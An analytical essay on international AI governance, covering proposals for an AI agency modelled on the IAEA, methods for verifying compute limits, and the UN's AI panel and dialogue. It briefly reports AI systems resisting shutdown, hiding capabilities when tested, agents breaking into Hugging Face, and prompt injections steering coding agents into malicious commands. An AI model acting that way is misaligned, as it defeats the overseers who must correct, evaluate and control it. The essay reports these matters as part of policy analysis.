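Later proposals are more specific. Belfield combines an International AI Agency with domestic regulation, an agreement on secure chips and an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies to develop frontier AI. The chip agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If it followed the treaty closely, countries would get advanced chips in return for accepting safeguards on their use, which would give the agency something to offer. The American-led partnership is harder to reconcile with the rest, because China would have to accept inspection under a plan that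 also creates a rival bloc.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's 2025 proposal for a UN-convened agency backed by a new "Grand Bargain". The United States and China would start negotiating immediately and have a first version ready by 2028. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) makes a more modest proposal, that the UN have technical staff who can examine the work of frontier laboratories. British and American institutes already test frontier models under voluntary agreements, and he asks why two countries should have this assurance while the other 191 do not.

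Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026) rejects testing before release as far too little and calls for a prohibition, which would also need verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares Belfield's scheme with several others, including a "pause button" for compute, and finds that all of them depend on verification technology that is not ready. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that he thought an AI counterpart of the IAEA was unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control.

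### Five jobs under one name

"An IAEA for AI" can refer to a body that does any of at least five jobs: assessing the science, setting standards, inspecting, sharing the benefits and responding to emergencies. Two people who support the idea may therefore want quite different institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions and groups them into four kinds of body, some of which resemble other organisations much more than the IAEA.

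For scientific assessment, the usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its authors review published research rather than doing their own, and governments approve the summary line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings later. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Ho and colleagues point out that there was much less research on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, and that such a body might be too slow for the field. The UN's Scientific Panel already does a version of this job.

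The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for air travel and audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but does not supervise the airlines itself. A country that falls short risks having its airlines shut out of other countries' airspace, so governments have a strong commercial reason to comply. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries could similarly refuse AI imports from states that an AI organisation had not certified. This model needs less access to secrets than the IAEA's because the auditors examine regulators instead of laboratories. It is weaker for AI than for aviation, however, because most countries import their frontier AI from the United States or China, and a small country that refused it would probably suffer more than the exporter.

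CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a shared research centre with no authority over anyone else's work. Its member states jointly pay for equipment that few of them could afford alone. Ho and colleagues propose a similar project for AI safety, with its own compute and access to leading models. Companies might refuse that access for fear of theft, and the project might draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where the dangerous systems are. Neither problem rules the project out, but it would have no power to make anyone use the safety techniques it developed.

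The IAEA's programmes offer a model for sharing benefits. The agency helps members use nuclear technology in medicine and farming, and keeps a reserve of reactor fuel for countries that cannot buy any. Ho and colleagues also mention Gavi, a partnership that negotiates bulk vaccine purchases for poorer countries. An AI body could similarly buy access to models in bulk, though access does little for a clinic without reliable electricity or trained staff.

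Emergency response is the part of the IAEA's work closest to what Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026, but Ho and colleagues do not list it among their eight functions. Governments adopted two conventions within five months of the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how countries can ask for help. The IAEA runs an emergency centre that passes on the reports.

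| Job | Existing model | What an AI version could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | IPCC | Report on capabilities and risks | Evidence dates quickly |
| Standards | ICAO | Audit national AI regulators | Importers depend on the exporters |
| Inspection | IAEA | Check developers and data centres | The leading states must let it in |
| Sharing benefits | IAEA assistance, Gavi | Buy or provide access to AI | The same systems can do harm |
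| Emergency response | IAEA conventions of 1986 | Pass incident reports to all members | Governments may not know what happened |

An AI version of the 1986 conventions would not require inspections, and through it every member could receive the information that the US-China channel gives to only one government. Under it, Australia would have been entitled to a warning about the break-in at its Medicare portal if anyone in the United States had known about it.

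### Who would take the bargain?

The obvious thing to offer most countries in return for inspection is access to AI, but an agency would have to offer something scarce, such as advanced chips or guaranteed access to frontier systems. Few countries in the 1950s could have built a reactor without help, whereas billions of people already use AI and anyone can download an open-weight model for free. Events in 2026 have made guaranteed access more attractive. Accascina describes how the US government first suspended access to Anthropic's most capable model and then released it to about a hundred American institutions. A country that depends on such decisions might accept inspectors in return for a firm right to use the technology.

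Nuclear technology shared for peaceful use can also be put to other uses. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A general-purpose AI model is even harder to confine to one purpose. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest making membership of a shared AI body conditional on accepting its rules, but a government that stopped obeying them could still keep its copy of a model.

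The United States and China would gain little from access, because they already have the technology, but an agency could give them confidence about each other. Their position resembles that of the nuclear powers, which submit some civil plants to inspection as a gesture but exclude their weapons. A similar gesture on AI would not address other countries' worries, because the leading states would exclude the systems that cause them. Belfield replies to sceptics that the key states agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security. That agreement is necessary, but in 1946 both superpowers understood what an atomic bomb could do and still could not agree on who should open up first.

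An AI agency would also need an equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium that counts as a significant quantity. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that nuclear energy relies on specific materials that are unevenly spread around the world. Proposals for AI usually substitute compute, because chips and data centres are physical too. But Ho and colleagues cite research which found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, 8 kg would shrink to 8 grams in six years. The board of an AI agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each reduction would bring in new companies and countries with a reason to object.

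Private ownership is a smaller obstacle than it seems, since the IAEA already inspects commercial plants all over the world. Its agreements bind the state, which must make its companies cooperate, and the Additional Protocol lets a state protect trade secrets during a visit. AI companies also have some reasons to accept outside testing. Accascina thinks they value it as a credential, and a common inspection would reassure each company that its competitors faced the same rules.

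An AI developer that lets a British or American institute test its model may not want an international team that includes Chinese engineers near the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run. Weights are easier to steal unnoticed than plutonium, which is heavy, radioactive and tracked in the plant's accounts. A copy of them fits on a few storage drives, and the original stays where it was. An agency could reduce the risk by sending its tests to the company and having inspectors watch the results on the company's own machines, but the agency would then have to trust that the company was running the same model it sold to the public.

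## Could inspectors check whether states keep an AI agreement?

Inspectors could already check a few simple promises, such as one to keep a known data centre switched off. Any "responsible pacing" would probably need a limit on the size of training runs, which inspectors could not yet check reliably. Several groups of researchers think a few years of serious work would make that possible. There is no known way to check some other promises, including one to delete every copy of a model.

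Most proposals start by counting chips. An AI developer also needs data and algorithms, but these are easy to hide because they fit on storage drives. Electricity has too many other uses for its consumption to be strong evidence of AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore bases its whole scheme on accounting for compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI system.

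### How many chips does a large training run need?

Engineers measure compute in operations (single additions or multiplications) or in chips multiplied by time. The number of operations is only a proxy for danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses a limit on operations because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write a rule about safety itself.

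Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10^26 operations or more. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. A single H100 would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 2.9 million days, to complete a run of 10^26 operations. A developer could finish the run in 100 days with about 29,000 chips, each drawing roughly a kilowatt.

Published proposals set the limit anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The limit chosen largely determines how visible a violation would be.

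| Limit (operations) | H100 chips needed for 100 days | Power | Would satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.3 MW | No |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 3 MW | Probably not |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 MW | Probably, unless the owner hides it |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 290 MW | Yes, and hiding it would be difficult |

A violation also gets easier to hide as algorithms improve, because training then needs fewer chips. Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold fall every two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, the run that needs 29,000 chips today would need 2,900 in two years. The estimate is at least three years old and the true rate is uncertain. After two years, the run would need about 7,200 chips if efficiency only doubled each year, or about 1,200 if it rose fivefold each year. Faster chips would reduce the number further.

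Even without better algorithms, a developer could complete the original run with 10,000 chips in about 290 days instead of 100. An agreement that relies on spotting big sites therefore needs to set its limit well above what a medium-sized site could do in a year.

### Finding the chips

*Summary* (2026), by the American research group Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that governments checking an agreement would want to know where the chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting systems can do. Methods for locating chips are the most advanced.

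A register would list every AI chip with its serial number, owner and location. Governments could compile one fairly easily for new chips because few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and three companies make the special memory. Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. It identified the buildings that house only 15% of them, but it looked only for large sites, and a compulsory register would find many more.

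Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would still be missing after further tracing. These probably belong to many owners. If one owner had them all, and each was as fast as an H100, they could complete the 10^26 run in three days.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors could pick serial numbers at random from the chip register and ask to see those chips, rather than checking every one. Suppose someone has secretly moved 29,000 of 20.2 million registered chips. Each draw has a 0.14% chance of picking a missing chip, so about 1,600 draws give a 90% chance of picking at least one. If the secret training run needs only 2,900 chips, inspectors must draw about 16,000 for the same chance. They would have to repeat this every 100 days or so to catch a run before it ended. That is a lot of work but not absurd, since the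 IAEA checks about 25,000 seals a year. However, sampling cannot find chips that were never registered.

A register would also give a rival a list of possible targets, but Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Satellites can search for unregistered sites without anyone's permission, and the best clue is cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery that would look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of air-cooled unit as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. An automatic classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis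 and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also say that a state that made an effort to conceal its chips might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

Electricity records can help inspectors identify data centres if the power company cooperates. Unlike an office, a data centre uses about the same amount of power day and night. But so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, and the US government has counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States.

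This soon becomes a problem, because if efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year, the 100-day run will need fewer than 10,000 chips in about 11 months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less compute, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of any agreement to fail. A strict register of new chips makes the problem more manageable, because inspectors only have to worry about chips that went missing before the agreement began, and those gradually become obsolete.

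### Going inside

Inspectors at a data centre could count chips, check serial numbers, look for hidden rooms and leave cameras behind. Nuclear inspectors already use equivalent methods. Baker's rough calculations suggest that the direct costs of inspecting AI chips would be less than ten times those of nuclear safeguards, and possibly lower than them. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000. He puts the cost of interrupting work at 0.006% of world output, against 0.002% for nuclear plants. His figures predate most of the present building boom, but he deliberately chose pessimistic assumptions. The figures would have to be badly wrong for cost to be the main obstacle.

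Inspectors visiting a data centre can see what equipment it holds but not what the equipment is doing, because a rack of chips looks much the same whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. They can easily tell whether the data centre is switched off, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the fallback if nothing subtler works. A total halt at declared sites would therefore be much easier to check than a moderate limit, although governments are far less likely to agree to it.

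The nuclear record suggests that states cheating on an AI agreement would use secret facilities. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. States that cheated built secret plants instead. The IAEA has investigated hidden plants in four countries, and it learned of those in Iran, North Korea and Syria mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on such tips too. The best-equipped intelligence agencies belong to the states it would be inspecting, but that may not matter much if the United States and China are each eager to expose the other.

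### Asking the staff

Hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and it is hard to keep that many people quiet. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these counts leave out many builders and suppliers. Inspectors could interview staff about an agreed list of subjects, and governments could protect and pay those who report violations. Regulators already use both methods in other industries. Neither needs new technology, so states could start using them sooner than any verification device.

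It is unclear how well insider reporting would work against a determined government. A violator could choose a small team of loyal people and watch them closely. In a country where reporting a state secret means prison, a reward may not persuade many people to come forward. AI is also taking over more of the engineering, so fewer people know what is going on. Insider reporting is still worth having because it makes other kinds of cheating riskier. Someone who tampers with a camera or a chip needs helpers, and any of them might report it.

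Interviews could expose trade secrets if the questions went beyond the agreed subjects. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but advise against developing such detectors because governments could easily abuse them.

### Watching the chips at work

To check a limit on training, inspectors need to know what the chips are computing. They can look inside the chips, on the cables between them, or at physical signs such as power use.

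Chips could keep a signed record of each job. Many already have some of the necessary security features, but researchers have often broken such features, and a rival would have a strong motive to do the same. Flaws in the hardware are usually permanent, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect new features to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. They also doubt that either side could prove that a chip contained nothing besides these features.

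Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because both sides can examine a simple device and fit it to existing machines. A network tap, for instance, records samples of the data passing between chips. Inspectors can then rerun part of the declared job to check whether the results match. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to log a whole cluster's traffic. The log would be raw evidence of how the owner used the compute, and others would have to judge whether that use was allowed. It would not cover chips outside the cluster.

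In the most direct recent test, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the electric current during 23.4 hours of activity. He taught a program to recognize permitted work, meaning idling and running a model for users, and to flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training he had disguised in five ways. In a separate test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

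The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip in a cluster of 29,000 did the same, inspectors would get about 79,000 false alarms a day. They could ignore most of these by responding only when thousands of chips raise alarms together, as they would during a large training run, but nobody has yet shown how well that works. The model in the test was also tiny, and Kimpson did not test an operator who keeps adjusting the disguise to beat the detector. His method depends on an honest and complete recording of permitted work at the start. If the operator corrupts that recording, the monitor can miss training without giving any sign of a problem.

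Other detectors instead learn from examples of training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) identified training with 97% accuracy and that Rahman and Tajdari (2026) reached 98% across nine types of chip. But Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate fell to 43% against one disguise that their detector had not been trained on. These results suggest that detecting training from physical signals is promising, but that work on disguises and on detectors that can counter them is at an early stage.

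Harack and colleagues think a focused effort could design, build and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months, but they allow a few years for the complete system. The shorter estimate seems optimistic. According to Baker and colleagues, precise checks might need a device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices, and the best network taps would require manufacturers to redesign equipment around the chips.

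### Testing the models together

Some rules would cover what a model can do, such as a ban on companies releasing systems that help people make biological weapons. To check compliance, inspectors would have to test the model, which its owner will not want to hand over. Chips with a feature called confidential computing can run an agreed program on data from several parties without revealing any party's data to the others. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK's AI Security Institute used this kind of technology for confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit organisation. The pilot shows that the idea can work in practice between friendly partners, but not that it would withstand attack by a hostile intelligence service.

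The tests are a weaker point than the equipment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear checks rest on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in advance. Two laboratories weighing the same piece of plutonium should get the same answer, but two teams testing the same model may not, because the result depends on the testers' skill and a model that detects the test may not show its dangerous abilities.

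Reporting only a pass or fail would limit what a rival learned about the model, but it would also give the rival little basis for disputing the result. The test questions would still reveal what the tester feared.

### Copies, cheap training and secrets

Sceptics often object that software, unlike plutonium, is too easy to copy. Supporters of chip counting reply that a copy does nothing without chips to run it. That reply is strong for uses that need thousands of chips, such as a service with millions of customers or a very large cyberattack, but weak for a small group that needs only a few. Baker and colleagues mostly leave such small-scale use out of their scheme.

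Falling costs are a more serious difficulty, and Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can last. They think checks could cover the frontier for a while, so that governments can learn what the newest systems can do and prepare defences before similar systems become cheap. On this view an agreement gives governments time, and its value depends on how well they use it. They could gain more time by slowing chip production or restricting research into better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check limits on research, but warns that its work might also help people evade them. Such limits seem much harder to enforce than a limit on training, because some useful research needs few chips and produces only an idea.

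Most early proposals dealt with training, but a state that had promised to train no new models could still run its existing ones on the same chips and use them against others. Taps and signed records could in principle show which model was running and how much. To learn what it was being used for, inspectors would have to read the users' questions and the model's answers. A government might accept that for a commercial chatbot but would be unlikely to accept it for a system its spies use. Kimpson's sensor has a similar limit, because it classifies all running of models as permitted work and cannot distinguish a homework question from an attack.

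Technical researchers are most hopeful about protecting secrets during inspections, while governments will probably be least hopeful about this. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together. During a training run, the owner's equipment would produce short codes that commit the owner to the exact data and program without revealing them. The owner would later send the data to the neutral centre, where a program would check that the data matched the codes and complied with the rules. Only the result would leave the building. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

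The cryptography behind the codes is mature, but the buildings, cables and people around it are harder to trust, and one successful theft could be worth more to a rival than years of honest inspection. A monitoring device might also double as a tool for spying or sabotage, so both sides would have to vet its design and oversee its manufacture. A cheaper precaution, which states could take now, is to keep their big AI data centres away from secret military sites so that visiting inspectors would see less of anything else.

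### What could states check, and when?

Harack and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement by whether states could check compliance today and after five years of serious effort. They think states can already check contributions to a joint project, and could check rules on what data centres compute within five years, but not yet. They expect detailed rules on AI in weapons to remain difficult to check. The table shows how their ratings and the other evidence apply to particular promises. It rests on the large assumption that states let inspectors in.

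| Promise | Today | After some years of development |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a declared data centre switched off | Yes | Yes |
| Contribute chips or money to a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Build no new data centre above about 10 MW | Mostly, by satellite | Mostly |
| Send all new AI chips to registered sites | Probably, with access to the factories | Yes |
| Train nothing above an agreed limit at declared sites | Only roughly, through staff and records | Probably |
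| Release only models that have passed an agreed test | No | Probably, though the test may miss dangers |
| Do no large training run at a hidden site | Only for very large runs | Depends on how fast efficiency improves |
| Follow detailed rules on AI in weapons | Barely | To a limited extent |
| Delete every copy of a model | No | No known method |
| Do no small-scale research on better algorithms | No | No known reliable method |

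The more hopeful entries rely on the judgement of a small group of researchers. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, co-wrote both large reports of 2025, and some of his co-authors on the Harack report work at organisations that campaign for such agreements. Baker and colleagues published theirs as a working paper without formal peer review. But they acknowledge what does not exist yet, and say that operators will probably be able to get around the technical checks until there is substantial progress.

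States need not wait to make an agreement until inspectors can check every part of it. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones, and he recommends starting with an incomplete system that states can strengthen quickly when they want to. A chip register with occasional visits would be a sensible start. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing needs even less verification, since a warning can be useful before anyone has confirmed it.

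Little money has gone into developing the proposed methods. Baker and colleagues report that research on one of the leading types of monitoring device received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, about the price of 137 H100 chips. They expected a further $2 million to $10 million from a funding round announced in 2025.

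## What have the UN's panel, dialogue and summit on AI achieved?

The UN has brought most of the world's countries into the discussion of AI and given them a common scientific report to start from. It has done much less to change how companies develop frontier AI, or how the United States and China govern it. Its AI bodies are very new. The Scientific Panel published its first report in July 2026, and the Global Dialogue has held only one full session. American support for the UN's work on AI fell away just as that work began to produce institutions, which is a more worrying sign.

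### From principles to institutions

In November 2021 the members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. It was the first text on AI ethics that almost every government accepted. The members agreed that states should keep humans responsible for what AI does, and that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. The Recommendation is not binding, and the United States was not a UNESCO member at the time. Because it was adopted a year before ChatGPT was released, it contains little about systems that might escape their developers' control.

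In October 2023 Guterres appointed the advisory body of about 40 experts that later judged an AI agency premature. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommends a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a network for building capacity, a global fund, a framework for data and an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

While they worked, each of the two largest AI states took a resolution to the General Assembly. The American one, in March 2024, encouraged countries to make AI safe, secure and trustworthy so that it could help with development. The Chinese one, in July, called for international help for poorer countries to build their own AI capacity. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, and each had well over 100 co-sponsors. Both were easy to support because neither required anything of companies that build frontier AI.

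The Global Digital Compact followed on 22 September 2024 as part of a larger agreement, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, governments promised to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI, and the Assembly created both on 26 August 2025, according to *The artificial intelligence we want*, from the UN's information centre for western Europe (UNRIC). Baerbock (2025), in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, called the Compact the world's first common agreement on how to govern AI. That description overlooks UNESCO's text, but the Compact went further by promising institutions.

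China supported the process throughout, whereas the United States turned against it after the change of administration in January 2025.

| Step | Date | Result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | November 2021 | Ethical principles | Not a member | In favour |
| US-led resolution | March 2024 | Principles for safe AI in development | Sponsor | Joined the consensus |
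| China-led resolution | July 2024 | Appeal for help with AI capacity | Joined the consensus | Sponsor |
| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | Promise of a panel and a dialogue | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus |
| Resolution 79/325 | August 2025 | Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | No vote | No vote |
| Appointment of the Panel | February 2026 | 40 members | Against | In favour |

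### Forty scientists and a recorded vote

Anyone with the right expertise could apply to join the Panel. The Secretary-General chooses 40 people, with no more than two from any one country or institution, and the General Assembly appoints them. Members serve for three years, independently of any government or company, according to *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The first 40 come from 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members. The United States therefore has one-twentieth of the seats, though it has three-quarters of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

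In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour of the list, with two abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The American vote was consistent with what Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told the Security Council the previous September, when he rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). A panel that reviews research is very different from centralised control, but a government that fears such control might reasonably expect advocates of it to cite the panel's findings.

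The vote could not stop the Panel, and two Americans serve on it. But the Panel has no right to demand models or test results from companies, and American companies own most of the evidence on frontier systems. A US government friendlier to the Panel could encourage them to share more.

The Panel's job is to assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Its mandate covers only civil uses, so UNRIC's description of it as an early warning system for threats including autonomous weapons is too broad. The Panel is also supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. It does not always manage this, since its report states that "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems".

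Unlike the IPCC's summaries, the report did not need governments' approval. This let the Panel publish within five months of its appointment. It also means no government has endorsed the findings, so a government that dislikes them can more easily ignore them.

The Global Dialogue has even less power. It can't adopt treaties or instruct companies. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and they summarize what participants said. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the first session. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, ran the secretariat jointly with UNESCO.

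### What the Panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. The Panel reports that the best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% by 2026. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. One study the Panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months.

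A test also becomes less useful when every good model passes it, because it cannot show which is better. Models may have memorised the answers during training. Some may also recognise a test and hide what they can do. AI companies design most safety tests themselves, and government experts mostly see the data that the companies choose to share.

Policymakers therefore face what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma. They need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. This is a good argument for the modest measures Guterres requested in September, such as exchanging information on safety risks, which would produce evidence sooner. It is a weaker argument for any particular limit on AI, because an early limit would have to be chosen when there is the least evidence.

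The findings on concentration help show which countries Guterres was addressing. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Guterres said he meant more than the two biggest countries, but any third country is far behind on these figures. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models, so they make most of the decisions about safeguards and release.

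On loss of control, the Panel reports that AI systems in laboratories have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will obey. Such laboratory results show that a behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. Evidence from outside the laboratory followed when OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July, ten days after the Panel published its report.

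The Panel's evidence on cyberattacks is more concrete. In April 2026 an AI model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Engineers on the Firefox browser fixed 423 security faults that month with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers could use the same abilities to find flaws before anyone repairs them. AI agents are targets too. In one set of tests, instructions hidden in the material they read tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

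Much of the report is about everyday benefits and harms, which matter more to many governments than runaway systems do. In an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary-school pupils in Türkiye, for example, pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better at mathematics practice than pupils without AI, and those with a tutoring program that gave hints did 127% better. In a later test, pupils who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The tutoring program reduced this harm, so the design of the software mattered as well as access to it.

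Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and their safeguards may not fit local conditions. A scam in East Africa, for instance, might use mobile money and a language that the developer never tested. Governments therefore have a reason to test models themselves, even when an American or British institute has approved them.

### How good is the shared evidence?

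The Panel's members broadly agree with the report, but none has to endorse every point. The report acknowledges that most studies of AI's effects come from rich, English-speaking countries, large firms and formal jobs, so their results may not hold for the two-thirds of workers who live elsewhere. It adds that researchers know little about what happens when many AI agents interact, and that nobody has defined "human oversight" in a way that a regulator can measure. The Panel would like developers to give national statistical offices more access, so that countries can track AI's effects on jobs, wages and trade.

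The report's evidence on economics is so mixed that two governments could cite it for opposite policies. Conservative forecasts put AI's contribution to productivity at under 1% over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. The Panel cites a relative fall of about 15% in young Americans' employment in jobs exposed to AI, but also Danish data that show almost no effect. It attributes the difference to national institutions, though age may explain part of it, since the American figure covers only workers aged 22 to 25.

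The report also shows signs of haste. Its executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The body makes a narrower claim, that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The mistake does not affect the main conclusions, but an official who wants to dismiss the report could quote it.

The Panel depends heavily on a few outside groups. Its charts of test scores, capability growth and company spending all adapt data from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose chip figures also appear in the inspectors' proposals. Epoch's work is careful and public, but the UN has not yet created an independent source of evidence on frontier AI. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by about 30 governments that covers many of the same topics. The UN report has wider ownership, since every member state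 received it and experts from countries such as Burkina Faso and Saint Kitts and Nevis helped to write it.

The report's use of the word "verification" could mislead diplomats. The Panel uses it to mean checking that an AI system works as intended, which it considers an open problem. Checking that another state is keeping an agreement is a different task. If the leading AI states took up "responsible pacing", they would also need an assessment of this second task, which the Panel could sensibly include in a future thematic brief.

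### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue held its first session on 6 and 7 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) describes a meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society, with sessions on AI's risks and opportunities, unequal access, international cooperation and human oversight.

At the opening, Guterres proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge for AI companies with three rules. A company should not release a system that children can reach without testing it specifically for children, under independent oversight. It should not allow its AI to make sexual images of children, and it should detect, report and remove any such images. When a child shows signs of distress, the system should stop and connect the child to a human who can help. Two weeks earlier, Guterres had asked every major AI company to publish its use of carbon, water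 and land, and to run its data centres on renewable energy by 2030. He told the Dialogue that "a few companies have taken first steps".

He also asked countries to agree on how they test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. In January the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had suggested that the Dialogue pursue this through a global roadmap with an annex on frontier AI. The annex would contain a common testing framework, shared categories of risk, thresholds for disclosure and basic transparency requirements. The Dialogue had no power to adopt such a plan, and in November Guterres was still asking states for most of these measures.

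The most important dispute, over whether international bodies should govern AI, predated the meeting. The United States had already rejected the idea, while China supported a UN role. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a dialogue held on 23 July, describes a growing disagreement. The UN's process can continue without American support, but its rules would bind American companies only if the United States, or the countries where those companies sell, decided to enforce them.

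### Were 111 countries really new to the discussion?

Guterres said in November that 111 of the countries at the Geneva session had never taken part in a discussion of AI before, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*, which relays a report by UN News. This cannot be literally true, because the General Assembly had adopted at least four texts on AI in 2024, including one on its military uses, and UNESCO's members had negotiated a text of their own on AI in 2021.

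Guterres's remark is most likely based on a statistic in the Panel's report, taken from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, are not engaged in major discussions on governing AI. In 2024, the UN's advisory body had used the same number for countries that belonged to none of seven AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the G7 ministers' statement and the Bletchley Declaration from the first AI Safety Summit. If 111 of those 118 countries went to Geneva, his remark makes sense, although he should have specified which discussions he meant.

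This explanation is only a guess, but it allows a rough check. If seven of the 118 countries stayed away and every other UN member came, 186 countries took part. Guterres had told the opening session that 193 nations were "stepping through" the door together, but that seems to be the number invited rather than the number that attended.

Even a somewhat smaller figure would be an achievement, because small countries had often learned of AI rules after a few rich countries had written them, and now they had a meeting where they could object. How much that matters depends on what they could influence there. A delegate can speak for three minutes and then read a co-chairs' summary without affecting any decision about a frontier system.

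### The summit in Bridgetown

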